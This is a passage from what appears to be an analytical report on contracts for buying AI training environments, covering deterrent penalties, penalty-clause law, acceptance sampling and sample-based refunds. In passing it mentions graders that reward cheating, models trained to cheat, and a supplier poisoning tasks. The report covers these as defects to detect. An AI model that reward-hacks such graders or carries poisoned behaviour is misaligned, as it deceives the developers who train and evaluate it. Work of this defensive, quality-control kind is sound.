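When defects are this rare, the chance of catching one depends heavily on the audit rate. If the five bad tasks were among 50,000 and the buyer still examined 20, the chance of catching any would be 0.14 per cent and the penalty multiplier would be about 700. With the order of 1,000 tasks, the buyer would need to examine about 185 to have an even chance of catching at least one.

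The factor of 15 also depends on reviewers being able to tell the five bad tasks from the 30 or so ordinary defects in a careful delivery, because a single discovery now has to trigger the penalty. If they can't, they will find at least one defect, and so impose the penalty, in 35 per cent of audits of careful deliveries and 39 per cent of audits of deliveries with five extra bad tasks. The factor then rises to about 22. A contract could reduce this problem by applying the single-discovery rule only to faults that careful work almost never produces, such as an invented record of a blind solve.

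### Objections to very large penalties

In the example, reviewers never condemn a sound task. That is optimistic, since some of the apparent cheats in Rajan's tests were correct fixes. If reviewers wrongly condemn 10 per cent of sound tasks, a careful supplier will trigger the three-defect rule 43 per cent of the time and a careless one 95 per cent. The penalty then has to be about $575,000, and a careful supplier can expect to lose about $245,000 of its $400,000 profit. It would have to charge much more or stop selling to this buyer. Raising the trigger to five defects helps. A careful supplier then pays 8 per cent of the time, the penalty falls to about $484,000 and the supplier's average loss falls to about $38,000. Confirming each finding with a test that both sides can run would help more.

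People may also be reluctant to impose severe punishments. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high, which lowers the detection probability as the fine goes up. Something similar could easily happen inside an AI developer, where an employee who needs more tasks from a small start-up next quarter might record a doubtful grader as a minor mistake rather than trigger a penalty that could bankrupt the start-up.

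Small suppliers are also likely to be averse to risk. A firm with nine employees would probably rather lose $15,000 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million. Becker showed that raising the fine by a given percentage deters someone averse to risk more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage. A buyer could therefore set the penalty somewhat below g/(q₁ − q₀). However, careful suppliers would also fear a rare, ruinous mistake and would want a higher price for bearing the risk. Garvie and Keeler (1994), writing about environmental enforcement, cite earlier work which found that the maximum fine may not be best when offenders are averse to risk.

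People with experience of the courts often believe that certainty of punishment deters criminals more than severity does. In Becker's model, this implies that criminals like risk. If suppliers did too, a rare, heavy penalty would deter them less than the formula predicts. Field experiments are a better guide to this question than theory.

A larger penalty also gives the supplier more reason to hide its defects. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) modelled offenders who can spend money to avoid detection and found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. The buyer in the example draws tasks at random after delivery, so the supplier can't save its best work for the audit, but it can still make defects harder to recognise, for example by writing convincing explanations for graders it has never tested.

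Suppose a careless supplier can spend $50,000 on hiding defects and so cut the share that reviewers recognise from 70 to 35 per cent. Its chance of paying the penalty falls from 82 to 35 per cent. At a penalty of $368,000, this saves it about $174,000 on average, so careless work is again more profitable than careful work, by about $124,000 after the $50,000 expense. The buyer could make the two equally profitable by raising the penalty to about $728,000. But the same concealment would then save a careless supplier about $343,000, giving it reason to look for even better ways to hide defects. Spending more on skilled reviewers could deter careless work equally well without strengthening the incentive to hide defects.

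A flat penalty may also fail to discourage worse offences. Stigler used the term *marginal deterrence* for the extra deterrent against doing something worse. In his example, a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 lacks this deterrent and might as well take $5,000. In the example contract, the $368,000 penalty is just large enough to deter ordinary carelessness. But a supplier that spends only $150 a task and delivers 60 per cent defects saves $450,000 and pays the penalty almost every time, which leaves it about $86,000 better off than a careful supplier.

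A penalty that rises with the number of defects found would solve this. Reviewers find 4.2 defects on average in the careless delivery and 0.42 in the careful one, so a charge of about $79,000 for each defect found would cancel the $300,000 gain. The supplier with 60 per cent defects would then owe about $667,000 on average, well over its savings. Careful suppliers would pay about $33,000 on average and presumably add it to their prices. The charge is far higher than the price of a $1,000 task because reviewers catch only 1.4 per cent of defects, so each one they find represents about 71 in the delivery.

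Stigler gives another reason for penalties to rise with the gain. Repeated offending raises the chance of being caught, so an offender who understands this will offend rarely and for large sums. If the chance of being caught for one offence is p, the chance of being caught at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A supplier that slipped five bad tasks into every quarterly delivery, with a 6.8 per cent chance of being caught each time, would have a 43 per cent chance of being caught within two years.

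### Penalty clauses in American law

American courts will enforce *liquidated damages*, a sum that the parties fix in advance so that nobody has to prove the exact loss later, but not a *penalty clause*, which sets a sum too large to be a reasonable estimate of that loss. For goods, the rule comes from section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commerce that the states enact individually. The version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-718* page voids an unreasonably large sum and requires the agreed amount to be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss and the difficulty of obtaining another adequate remedy.

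Environments combine software with specialist labour, so a court might not treat them as goods, but this would probably make little difference. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, has almost the same test in section 356, which the Washington Court of Appeals (1989) quotes in full. The Restatement's drafters revised the older rule to match the Code. Neither test includes the supplier's gain or its chance of being caught, the only two quantities in Becker's condition.

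The clearest obstacle is the Texas Supreme Court's *Phillips v. Phillips* (1991). A divorcing couple put their oil and gas holdings into a partnership, which the former husband managed. Their agreement required him to pay his former wife ten times her actual damages if he breached her trust. A jury found that he had favoured himself, failed to keep proper books and obstructed her attempts to examine them. It put her damages at $300,000, and she asked for ten times that amount.

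An economist would recommend a multiplier in these circumstances, because a partner who obstructs audits is hard to catch. The court still held that the clause was a penalty "on its face", with no need to examine the facts. It reasoned that anyone applying a multiplier must first determine the actual damages, so the damages can't be too difficult to estimate. And multiplying a known loss by ten is not an attempt to forecast it. A clause that made an environment supplier pay "15 times the buyer's loss" would fail in Texas for the same reasons.

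A fixed sum has a better chance of being enforced, especially if the parties can show how they arrived at it. In a later case, Justice Bland of the same court recounts that two lower courts enforced a clause because its sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that was hard to predict at signing. A buyer of environments could make a similar argument, since an audit of 20 tasks can't reveal every defect in 1,000 and the damage to a trained model is hard to price.

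That argument can cover the undetected defects in the delivery that failed the audit, because the buyer has paid for them and may have trained on them. It does not cover other deliveries, in which the supplier may have been careless without being caught. The multiplier 1/q is meant to make up for that undetected carelessness, and to that extent the sum is not an estimate of loss from the breach. None of these decisions concerned a random audit, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a sum that covered both the failed delivery and the others.

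In the careless delivery, the buyer paid $300,000 for the 300 defective tasks and, at Mechanize's estimate, spent another $720,000 on computing to train on them. A penalty of $368,000 is well below the combined loss of about $1 million, so the buyer could plausibly defend it as an estimate of that loss. A penalty of g/q, the gain divided by the probability of detection, stays within the loss L only if q is at least g/L, which here is 29 per cent. If the court ignored the computing costs, the loss would equal the gain, and any multiplier above 1 would push the penalty above the loss.

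The $22,000 penalty for the supplier that skimped on five tasks is close to the buyer's loss of about $17,000, including computing costs. The buyer would need to prove very large damage to its model to justify the $1.5 million penalty for the supplier that took $100,000 to tamper with five tasks.

The form of the sum matters as well as its size. A Dallas employer lost its agreed damages because it had set a single sum for every kind of breach, according to TCJL's *Dallas Court of Appeals Rules That One Size Fits All Liquidated Damages*, an account by a Texas legal-reform group. A flat $368,000 payment has a similar weakness, because a careful supplier with an unlucky sample, whose 30 defects cost the buyer about $102,000, would owe as much as one whose delivery was nearly worthless. A charge that rises with the number of defects is easier to defend in court and gives suppliers a reason to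 avoid each additional defect. Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses*, which discusses Californian property leases and construction, describes one court that rejected daily delay charges that could continue forever and another that upheld a charge of 10 cents per square foot for each day a shop stayed closed.

Disputes of this kind can be slow and hard to predict. In *Marathon Oil v. Mercuria Energy America*, a case about missed gas deliveries, the Texas Business Court ruled in October 2025 that it could not decide whether the agreed damages were a penalty because some facts were unresolved (Andrews, 2025). According to the opinion, the company that broke the contract has to prove that the gap between the agreed sum and the actual loss is too great. This helps a buyer of environments because the supplier would have to produce the evidence. But the supplier could also contest a large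 penalty long after the audit, which weakens the threat.

Some economists think courts should enforce whatever penalties informed companies agree to. *A theory of efficient penalty* sets out this view and the main objection to it, that a severe penalty can force a party to carry out a contract even when breaking it and paying compensation would be cheaper for everyone. Agreeing to damages can also help a seller win business because it signals commitment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's journal. In the example, the $368,000 clause costs a careful supplier about $3,000 on average and a careless one about $303,000, so a supplier's willingness to sign is some evidence of its care, even before any audit.

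### The British test

Courts in the United Kingdom give buyers more freedom to set a sum that deters breach. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agreed sum can be enforceable even if it is meant to deter and isn't a genuine estimate of loss. It is unenforceable only if it is "out of all proportion" to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it can't be simply to punish the other side.

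The court drew on a 1915 case about Dunlop, a tyre manufacturer. Dunlop's dealers had agreed to pay £5 for every tyre they sold below the list price. Dunlop lost nothing directly when a dealer sold one tyre a shilling too cheaply, but widespread undercutting would have damaged its distribution system, and the judges upheld the £5. The 2015 ruling also covered Barry Beavis, a motorist who overstayed a two-hour parking limit by 56 minutes. *A reinterpretation of consumer protection law*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the court upheld his £85 charge and allowed for legitimate interests that are not financial.

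An AI developer could similarly argue that it has to rely on small samples, and that a supplier who exploits this endangers the whole system of checking as well as one batch of tasks. This would justify some multiplier above the direct loss. The court also said that when well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, judges should start with a strong presumption that the agreed consequences are legitimate. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) records that the court upheld both disputed clauses in the Cavendish contract, which the parties had negotiated for six months with experienced lawyers on each side. A start-up with one large customer might not count as having similar bargaining power. A multiplier of 15, or 700, could still be out of all proportion if the parties never explained how they had reached it.

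British law also applies the penalty rule only to payments triggered by a breach of contract. According to the National Archives text, the rule does not cover ordinary terms such as payments that vary with the standard of performance. The buyer in the example could therefore offer $632,000 for the 1,000 tasks, plus $368,000 if reviewers find fewer than three defects. This would give the supplier the same incentive as a $1 million price with a $368,000 penalty. Judges would look at the substance of such an arrangement, though they accept that its wording can sometimes decide whether the rule applies. Australia's highest court has held that some payments can be penalties even without a breach.

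If a court strikes out a clause, the buyer can usually still claim its actual loss, as the Dallas employer could. But an ordinary claim has no multiplier, so whether it deters the supplier depends on which losses the buyer can recover. In the careless delivery, the supplier has an 82 per cent chance of having to repay the $300,000 price of the defective tasks. That costs it about $247,000 on average, less than the $300,000 it saved. If the buyer could also recover its computing costs, the average would be about $840,000. Scale AI's standard terms exclude such indirect losses, so a buyer might gain more from negotiating to remove that exclusion than from a multiplier that a court may refuse to enforce. The buyer would still have to prove the loss across all 1,000 tasks from a sample of 20. Calculating refunds by applying the sample's defect share to the whole delivery does this without a multiplier.

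## Sampling inspection and supplier penalties in manufacturing

Manufacturers can penalize careless suppliers without fining or suing them. They examine a random sample from each delivery, send the whole delivery back if the sample contains too many defects, and inspect later deliveries more strictly. The American military set out this procedure in its standard MIL-STD-105, which it withdrew in 1995. As Vandenbemden explains in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the method continues in an American standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, and an international one, ISO 2859-1. ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 dates from 2003 and is due for revision. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the third edition of ISO 2859-1 in January 2026.

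No public document shows an AI developer using these rules for training environments, so we can only infer how well they would work there.

### Accepting or rejecting a delivery

The last version of the military standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), defines a sampling plan by two numbers. The *sample size* is the number of items the inspector draws at random. The *acceptance number* is the largest number of defective items the sample may contain for the delivery to pass. The inspector finds both in the standard's tables, using the size of the delivery and the *acceptable quality level* (AQL), which is the highest average share of defective items that still counts as satisfactory.

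For a delivery of 1,000 tasks, the standard's usual sample size is 80. With an AQL of 2.5 per cent, the acceptance number is 5, so the buyer returns the whole delivery if the sample contains six or more defective tasks. Sample sizes grow much more slowly than deliveries, reaching only 500 for 50,000 tasks.

A plan's *operating characteristic curve* shows how likely a delivery is to pass at each defect rate. The table gives points on the curves for the normal plan, a tightened plan for suppliers with a bad record and a reduced plan for suppliers with a good record. The percentages come from the binomial formula and assume that reviewers recognise every defect.

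| Share of tasks defective | Passes normal inspection (80 examined, at most 5 defective) | Passes tightened inspection (80 examined, at most 3) | Passes reduced inspection (32 examined, at most 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 98% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 43% | 98% |
| 7% | 51% | 18% | 93% |
| 10% | 18% | 4% | 79% |
| 15% | 1% | 0.1% | 46% |

Under normal inspection, a supplier exactly at the AQL has a 1.5 per cent chance of an undeserved rejection, called the *producer's risk*. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that a delivery the buyer would want to reject passes inspection. For a delivery with 10 per cent defects, it is 18 per cent. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual targets as 5 per cent for the producer's risk and 10 per cent for the consumer's risk.

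Stricter plans need larger samples. In one of the chapter's examples, the inspector examines 134 items from a delivery of 1,000 and accepts the delivery if at most three are defective. This plan passes 97 per cent of deliveries with 1 per cent defects and only 8 per cent of those with 5 per cent defects. Sampling in two stages can reduce the work. The inspector first examines 88 items, accepting the delivery if at most one is defective and rejecting it if at least four are. If two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 88 and rejects the delivery if the total reaches five. This protects the buyer about equally well, and for a delivery with 1 per cent defects it requires about 106 examinations on average instead of 134.

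Under the military standard, a supplier has no right to deliver any defective item, and the AQL only helps determine whether the delivery as a whole passes. An AQL of 2.5 per cent therefore does not entitle a supplier to deliver 25 bad tasks in every 1,000. A contract for environments could make the same distinction by requiring the supplier to replace every bad task found, but imposing rejection or a penalty only if the number of bad tasks in the sample exceeded the acceptance number. Careful suppliers would then not be in serious breach over a few mistakes.

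The standard also classifies defects as critical, major or minor and allows a different AQL for each class. A critical defect is likely to endanger people or prevent a major product, such as an aircraft, from performing its function. A major defect causes an item to fail or makes it much less useful, and a minor defect has little effect on its use. A buyer of environments might classify a grader that rewards wrong answers as a critical defect and an untidy prompt as a minor one, and reject a delivery after finding a single critical defect.

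### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Every supplier starts on normal inspection. After that, its record determines how strictly the inspector treats it, according to these rules from the 1989 standard:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector rejects two deliveries out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five deliveries in a row pass |
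| Tightened to a stop | The number of deliveries rejected under tightened inspection reaches five |
| Normal to reduced | Ten deliveries in a row pass, their samples contain few defects in total, production is steady and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One delivery fails or gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular or late, or other conditions justify it |

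In the reduced plan for 1,000 tasks, if the sample has three or four defects, the delivery passes but the supplier goes back to normal inspection.

A supplier can repair and resubmit a rejected delivery, but only the first inspection of each delivery counts towards tightening, relaxing or stopping inspection. If inspection stops, it resumes only after the supplier has corrected the cause, and then at the tightened level.

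The stop rule in the earlier version of the standard, which Brown and Rutemiller describe, ended sampling after ten consecutive deliveries on tightened inspection. SQC Online's chart of the international rules, *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, shows the newer limit of five rejections. The newer rules also replace the count of ten good deliveries with a running score, which must reach at least 30 before reduced inspection can begin.

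These rules separate good suppliers from bad ones better than any single inspection. Suppose 5 per cent of a supplier's tasks are defective, twice the AQL. The supplier fails normal inspection about one time in five, and after 12 or 13 deliveries, on average, two failures fall close enough together to trigger tightened inspection. Under tightened inspection, it fails 57 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing five times in a row before its fifth failure is 7 per cent, so it will almost certainly face a stop unless it improves. A supplier exactly at the AQL would make about 1,200 deliveries, on average, before chance failures put it on tightened inspection, and would then have a 96 per cent chance of returning to normal inspection.

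According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the threat of rejection is meant to motivate producers through the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". After a rejection, a supplier of environments would have to check the 920 tasks that the buyer had not examined. If each took 50 minutes, the average for the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, and the experts earned the $150 an hour in Foody's example, the work would cost roughly $115,000.

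A supplier with 5 per cent defects would therefore lose about $24,000 per delivery on average under normal inspection and about $66,000 under tightened inspection. A supplier with 1 per cent defects would lose almost nothing under the normal plan and about $1,000 under the tightened one. Unlike in a suit for damages, the buyer would not have to prove its loss, but it would need a contractual right to reject the whole delivery. It would also have to inspect quickly. Under terms like Appen's, which allow five business days to ask for revisions, two full-time reviewers would have barely enough time to examine 80 tasks at 50 minutes each.

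Reduced inspection is meant to reward a clean record, but the savings go to whoever pays for the audits. If examining a task costs $600, cutting the sample from 80 tasks to 32 saves $28,800 per delivery. When the buyer pays, the supplier gains little except a lower chance of rejection. A contract that charged suppliers for audits would give them the whole saving and a stronger reason to keep a clean record.

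### Skip-lot sampling

The main addition to the 2026 international standard is *skip-lot* sampling, in which the inspector does not check some deliveries at all. It is available only for qualified producers and products, and the inspector has to choose at random which deliveries to skip, because a supplier that knew in advance could save its worst work for them.

An inspector with limited time could instead examine a few items from every delivery, but small samples separate good work from bad less reliably. Skip-lot sampling keeps the full sample for each delivery inspected, but careless deliveries are more likely to go uninspected. If a buyer examined one delivery in four, a supplier with 10 per cent defects would have about 21 per cent of its deliveries rejected, instead of 82 per cent. By Becker's reasoning, each rejection would have to cost the supplier four times as much to have the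 same effect. The supplier would bear part of that cost by losing its qualification and going back to regular inspection.

### Charge-backs and controlled shipping in the car industry

Carmakers also have penalties that fall between accepting a part and dropping its supplier. A *charge-back* is a bill to the supplier for costs that defective parts caused in the carmaker's factory, such as sorting through stock or stopping an assembly line. *Controlled shipping* requires a supplier with a serious quality problem to add an extra inspection before its parts leave the factory. Usually the supplier's own staff do this inspection at the first level, and an outside firm does it at the supplier's expense at the second. The details vary between carmakers.

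A charge-back for wasted computing would be the closest equivalent for environments, but an exclusion of indirect losses like the one in Scale AI's standard terms would probably rule it out. Controlled shipping would be easier to copy. After a failed audit, an independent reviewer paid by the supplier could run the reference solution, the do-nothing agent and a set of known cheats on every task until several deliveries in a row were clean. This would cost the supplier money and, unlike a fine alone, improve the tasks.

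Large buyers can go further and set requirements for the production process itself. In the early 1980s, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, Ford required all its suppliers to prove that their processes were under statistical control. The processes also needed a capability index above 1.5, which means roughly that the range of sizes the design allowed was more than 1.5 times as wide as the process's normal variation. Ford could insist on this because it bought so much. Smaller manufacturers may lack that influence, and the chapter recommends sampling to them because returned deliveries still give suppliers a reason to improve. The largest AI developers have similar influence over a start-up with three customers, though perhaps not over Mercor.

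### Models of inspection, penalties and rewards

Becker's condition for deterrence takes the audit rate as given, but audits cost money, and a buyer that trusts its supplier is tempted to skip them. In *Contract design and the control of quality in a conflictual environment*, Reyniers and Tapiero (1995) model this as a game in which the supplier chooses how much effort to put into quality and the manufacturer chooses whether to inspect. They use the game to examine how contract terms, such as penalties for defective units, change what both sides do.

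A simpler game illustrates the problem. Suppose that careless work saves the supplier $300,000 on a delivery, and that an audit costs the buyer $12,000, always reveals carelessness and then entitles the buyer to $400,000 from the supplier. If the supplier were always careful, the buyer would stop auditing, but if the buyer never audited, the supplier would always be careless. In the only stable outcome, both act at random. The buyer audits 75 per cent of deliveries, which makes the supplier's expected penalty for carelessness (0.75 × $400,000) equal to the $300,000 it saves. The supplier is careless in 3 per cent of deliveries, which makes the buyer's expected recovery from an audit (0.03 × $400,000) equal to the audit's $12,000 cost.

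If the penalty doubled to $800,000, both percentages would halve. If an audit cost twice as much, the buyer would still audit 75 per cent of deliveries, but the supplier would be careless in 6 per cent. So the supplier's behaviour depends on the cost of the buyer's audits, which doesn't appear in Becker's condition. The buyer could avoid this problem by committing to a fixed audit schedule. The switching rules help with this because they set how much the inspector examines, whatever the buyer thinks of the supplier that month.

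In their other paper of that year, *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer Contracts*, Reyniers and Tapiero study how price rebates and after-sales warranty costs affect the supplier's quality, the producer's inspection and the quality of the finished product. A later paper, *Producer–supplier contracts with incomplete information* (2001), models rebates and warranties when the producer doesn't know how good the supplier's parts are, and assumes that a rebate follows inspection on receipt. A buyer of environments could use a rebate for tasks that reviewers find broken at delivery and a warranty for graders whose loopholes appear only during training.

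*Penalties, rewards, and inspection* (Starbird, 2001) models a supplier that chooses its batch size and target quality to minimize its expected costs. The penalty or reward needed to make the supplier meet the buyer's quality target depends on the inspection policy, and under sampling inspection, penalties and rewards can substitute for each other.

Under the normal inspection plan for 1,000 tasks, a delivery with 2.5 per cent defects passes about 98 per cent of the time and one with 10 per cent defects passes 18 per cent of the time, a difference of 81 percentage points. If better work costs the supplier $80,000 more, passing has to be worth about $99,000 more to it than failing to justify the expense. The buyer can create that difference with a $99,000 penalty for failing, a $99,000 bonus for passing, or a mix adding up to the same amount. With the bonus, the buyer pays out almost every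 time and would presumably offer a lower basic price, but it never has to collect money from a small company that may not have any.

A buyer could also drop the acceptance number and pay separately for each good item. Baiman, Netessine and Kunreuther (2012) compare contracts based on an AQL with contracts under which the manufacturer pays a fixed amount for each good part and nothing for a defective one. The second kind doesn't require the manufacturer to specify a defect rate, but the model assumes that the manufacturer can inspect every part perfectly and at no cost. For environments, only the automatic checks come close to meeting this assumption. They can run the reference solution and a do-nothing agent on all 1,000 tasks at little cost, but they can't yet reliably determine whether a grader rewards the right behaviour.

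Paying for whatever passes a cheap check also encourages suppliers to work on passing it. *Vendor certification and appraisal* (Hwang, Radhakrishnan and Su, 2006) addresses this problem by comparing a buyer that inspects units and penalises defective ones with a buyer that requires the supplier to become certified and then pays for every unit. Inspection and certification both give only noisy information about the supplier's effort. A buyer that inspects wants a contract under which the supplier puts a lot of effort into quality and little into passing inspection.

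A supplier of training environments can prepare for an audit if the contract names the model that will attack the graders. It can run that model before delivery and fix only the loopholes the model finds. The buyer could reduce this risk by running a second, undisclosed attacker on the same sample of tasks. The second attacker's results would not trigger penalties, because the supplier never agreed to that test. But if a supplier's tasks nearly always withstood the named attacker and often failed against the other, the buyer would know that the supplier was tailoring its fixes to the audit.

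### Deming's case against acceptance sampling

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose ideas about quality greatly influenced Japanese industry, thought manufacturers should abandon acceptance sampling. In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, as Baudin (2017) recounts, he called it a waste of money and said it guarantees that "some customers will get defective products". A manufacturer that tolerates five bad items in 80 accepts in advance that bad items will get through. Inspection also comes too late, because the supplier has already made the defect and somebody has to pay for it. Deming wanted companies to improve the process that produced the defects and to form long relationships with few suppliers, instead of choosing the cheapest bid each time.

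His argument about cost is more precise. Let *p* be the share of items that are defective, *k₁* the cost of inspecting one item and *k₂* the cost of letting a defective item into production. If the buyer inspects a fraction *f* of the items, its average cost per item is

f·k₁ + (1 − f)·p·k₂.

This is a straight line in *f*, so the cheapest choice is always at one end. The buyer should inspect nothing if p is below k₁/k₂ and everything if p is above it. This is Deming's *all-or-none rule*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) notes that the rule holds only under four conditions. An important one is that the process is stable, so that p stays the same from one delivery to the next.

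When a production process is stable, acceptance sampling also fails to predict the quality of the items left uninspected. Suppose each item in a delivery of 1,000 independently has a 5 per cent chance of being defective, and an inspector finds six defective items in a sample of 80. On average, 46 of the other 920 will be defective, however many defects the sample contained. If the inspector rejects this delivery and accepts the next one, that decision reflects only chance differences between the samples.

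Under this rule, how much a buyer of environments should inspect depends on the supplier's defect rate. Suppose that examining a task costs $600 and that a defective one wastes its $1,000 price and the $2,400 of computing in Mechanize's estimate. The threshold is then $600/$3,400, or about 18 per cent, so the buyer should inspect nothing from a supplier known to deliver 3 per cent defects and everything from one known to deliver 30 per cent. If a bad grader also trained the model to cheat, and the damage brought the cost of a defect to $20,000, the threshold would fall to 3 per cent, and the buyer would have reason to inspect nearly every supplier's work in full. Nobody has published a good estimate of that damage, so developers can't yet use the rule to decide how much to inspect.

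Two good arguments support sampling despite Deming's rule. First, the rule requires the buyer to know p, and a buyer with a new supplier doesn't know it. A sample of 80 easily distinguishes a 3 per cent defect rate from a 30 per cent one, even if it adds little to what the buyer knows about a well-understood process. Second, the rule treats p as fixed, but an audit backed by a penalty is meant to lower it. A sample that finds nothing can still be worth its cost if the supplier worked more carefully because it expected the sample.

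Taylor and Wiggins (1997) argue that purchasing practices fall into two systems. In what they call the American system, buyers take competitive bids from many suppliers, place large orders, inspect the goods and threaten to reject them. In the Japanese system, buyers have long relationships with few suppliers, place small orders and do not inspect. Long relationships, which Deming preferred, can keep a supplier careful without inspection because it has future orders to lose.

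AI developers don't fit neatly into either system. By Kourabi and Patel's description, Anthropic's purchasing resembles the American system more than OpenAI's does. Either approach could work, but it would be dangerous to combine many suppliers competing on price with very little inspection, because suppliers would then fear neither rejection nor the loss of a valuable relationship. During its April 2026 freeze, Anthropic made the owners of environments test and repair their own work, which is close to what Deming advised.

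### Applying factory rules to training environments

Under the 1989 standard, each delivery should contain, as far as practical, a single type of product, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The international standard is intended for a continuing series of deliveries from one producer using one process, and ISO tells users to treat different processes separately. A batch of training tasks rarely meets these criteria. Different contractors write the tasks, some with help from a chatbot, and one delivery may cover tax law, spreadsheets and software repair.

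If the buyer draws tasks at random, the sample is a fair guide to the delivery's defect rate, however varied the tasks are. But last month's legal tasks, written by lawyers, are poor evidence about this month's coding tasks, written by engineers. The switching rules use past deliveries to predict later ones, so they would work best if the buyer kept a separate record for each field, and perhaps for each team of contractors. The military standard allows the inspector to divide a delivery into parts and sample each in proportion to its size, which would keep a small group of tasks from being missed by chance.

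Tasks that share an environment also share its faults. If 100 tasks in a spreadsheet clone all need the pivot menu, a fault in that menu makes all 100 defective. In a delivery of 1,000 tasks, that is a defect rate of 10 per cent, and normal inspection would reject the delivery at least 82 per cent of the time. Rejection is reasonable, since the tasks are useless until somebody fixes the menu, but the supplier made only one mistake and can correct it with one repair. A penalty that counted each task would treat this supplier like one whose contractors had written 100 bad graders. A fairer penalty would count separate causes as well as faulty tasks.

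The switching rules also work slowly when deliveries are infrequent. A car factory may receive a delivery every day, so 12 or 13 deliveries take about two weeks. An environment supplier that delivers once a quarter would need about three years to make that many, and by then the buyer would have moved on to new models and probably to new kinds of tasks. For the rules to have much effect, the buyer would have to divide its orders into weekly batches and examine a reasonable number of tasks from each, which costs more. A supplier with 10 per cent defects, however, would usually be on tightened inspection after two or three deliveries.

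The inspector's ability changes too. A factory gauge measures a bolt the same way every year, but newer AI models find more loopholes, as they did in Rajan's tests. If a buyer switched to a stronger attacker, a supplier's measured defect rate could more than double without any decline in its work, and the rules would place the supplier under tightened inspection. The buyer could prevent this by first running the new attacker on a few old deliveries and adjusting the AQL to the result.

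Acceptance sampling offers almost no protection against sabotage. If a malicious supplier poisoned five tasks in an otherwise perfect delivery of 1,000, the normal plan would accept the delivery even if reviewers found all five, because it allows up to five defects in the sample. If planted defects were classed as critical, finding one would be enough to reject the delivery, but a sample of 80 tasks would miss all five about two times in three.

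## Refunds by extrapolation and payment held back

An AI developer that has trained a model on faulty tasks can't return the training the way a factory returns a bad delivery, but it can still recover or withhold money. A *clawback* takes back money the buyer has already paid, and a *holdback* is part of the price that the buyer pays only after a set period without defects. Neither requires a punitive fine. No AI developer has said publicly that it uses either one with environment suppliers, so the evidence comes from American health care and from research on adulterated food.

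### How Medicare calculates a refund from a sample

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people and some younger people with disabilities, pays too many claims for anyone to check them all. Doctors, clinics and equipment firms submit the claims, and government contractors audit some of them afterwards. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, gives these auditors a sampling procedure in *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), parts of which it has since revised.

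The auditor chooses a provider and a period, lists the claims Medicare paid the provider for that period, and draws a random sample. Reviewers compare each sampled claim with the patient's medical records. If the provider doesn't produce the records, the claim counts as an overpayment. Underpayments count in the provider's favour. The auditor then applies the result to the whole list, which gives an *extrapolated refund*. A statistician must approve the method, and the auditor must keep the list and the random numbers so that someone else could repeat the draw.

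The same procedure would work for training tasks. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for 1,000 tasks, examines 20 at random and finds six defective. The *point estimate*, or best single guess, is that 30 per cent of the delivery is defective, so the refund would be $300,000. But an estimate from 20 tasks can easily be too high. In most situations CMS therefore has auditors demand only the lower limit of a one-sided 90 per cent confidence interval. Here, that limit is the defect share at which a sample of 20 would contain six or more defective tasks 10 per cent of the time. By the binomial formula it is about 16.6 per cent, which reduces the refund to about $166,000.

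Under a 2003 law, auditors may extrapolate only if there is a "sustained or high level of payment error" or if a documented attempt to educate the provider has failed to fix the problem. CMS accepts evidence such as an error rate of at least 50 per cent in an earlier review, a history of similar billing problems, and allegations by current or former employees. Providers can't contest the finding of a high error level before the agency or in court.

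These conditions protect providers from large demands based on a few mistakes, but they also weaken the deterrent, because a provider with no such evidence against it will usually repay only the faulty claims that auditors find. A contract for training tasks could instead allow extrapolation from the first audit.

### Why the expected refund does not depend on the audit rate

If the supplier had to refund only the six faulty tasks in the sample, it would lose $6,000 on a $1 million contract. Extrapolation removes this weakness. Let *N* be the number of tasks delivered, *n* the number audited, *v* the price of a task, *p* the share that is defective and *r* the chance that a reviewer recognises a defect. Reviewers find *npr* defects on average, and the refund is the total price, Nv, times the share found. The average refund is therefore

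Nv × (npr ÷ n) = Nvpr.

The expected refund does not depend on the sample size. With 20 audits in 1,000 tasks, each defect found stands for 50 in the delivery, and with 40 audits it stands for 25. Extrapolation therefore has much of the same effect as Becker's multiplier. A court also has less reason to treat the sum as a penalty, because it is an estimate of what the buyer overpaid.

The formula assumes that the buyer samples every delivery. If the buyer audits one quarterly delivery in four and ignores the rest, the average refund falls by three-quarters. Drawing one sample from the whole year's tasks would avoid this. Medicare auditors do something similar when they sample from months or years of claims.

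The lower limit depends on the sample size, as the table shows for a delivery of 1,000 tasks in which reviewers find 30 per cent of the sample defective.

| Tasks audited | Defects found | Refund for those tasks only | Refund at the point estimate | Refund at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | $6,000 | $300,000 | $166,000 |
| 40 | 12 | $12,000 | $300,000 | $204,000 |
| 80 | 24 | $24,000 | $300,000 | $233,000 |

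At $600 per audit, going from 20 audits to 40 costs the buyer another $12,000 and raises the refund by about $38,000. The lower limit therefore gives the buyer a reason to audit more tasks.

### Who bears the errors

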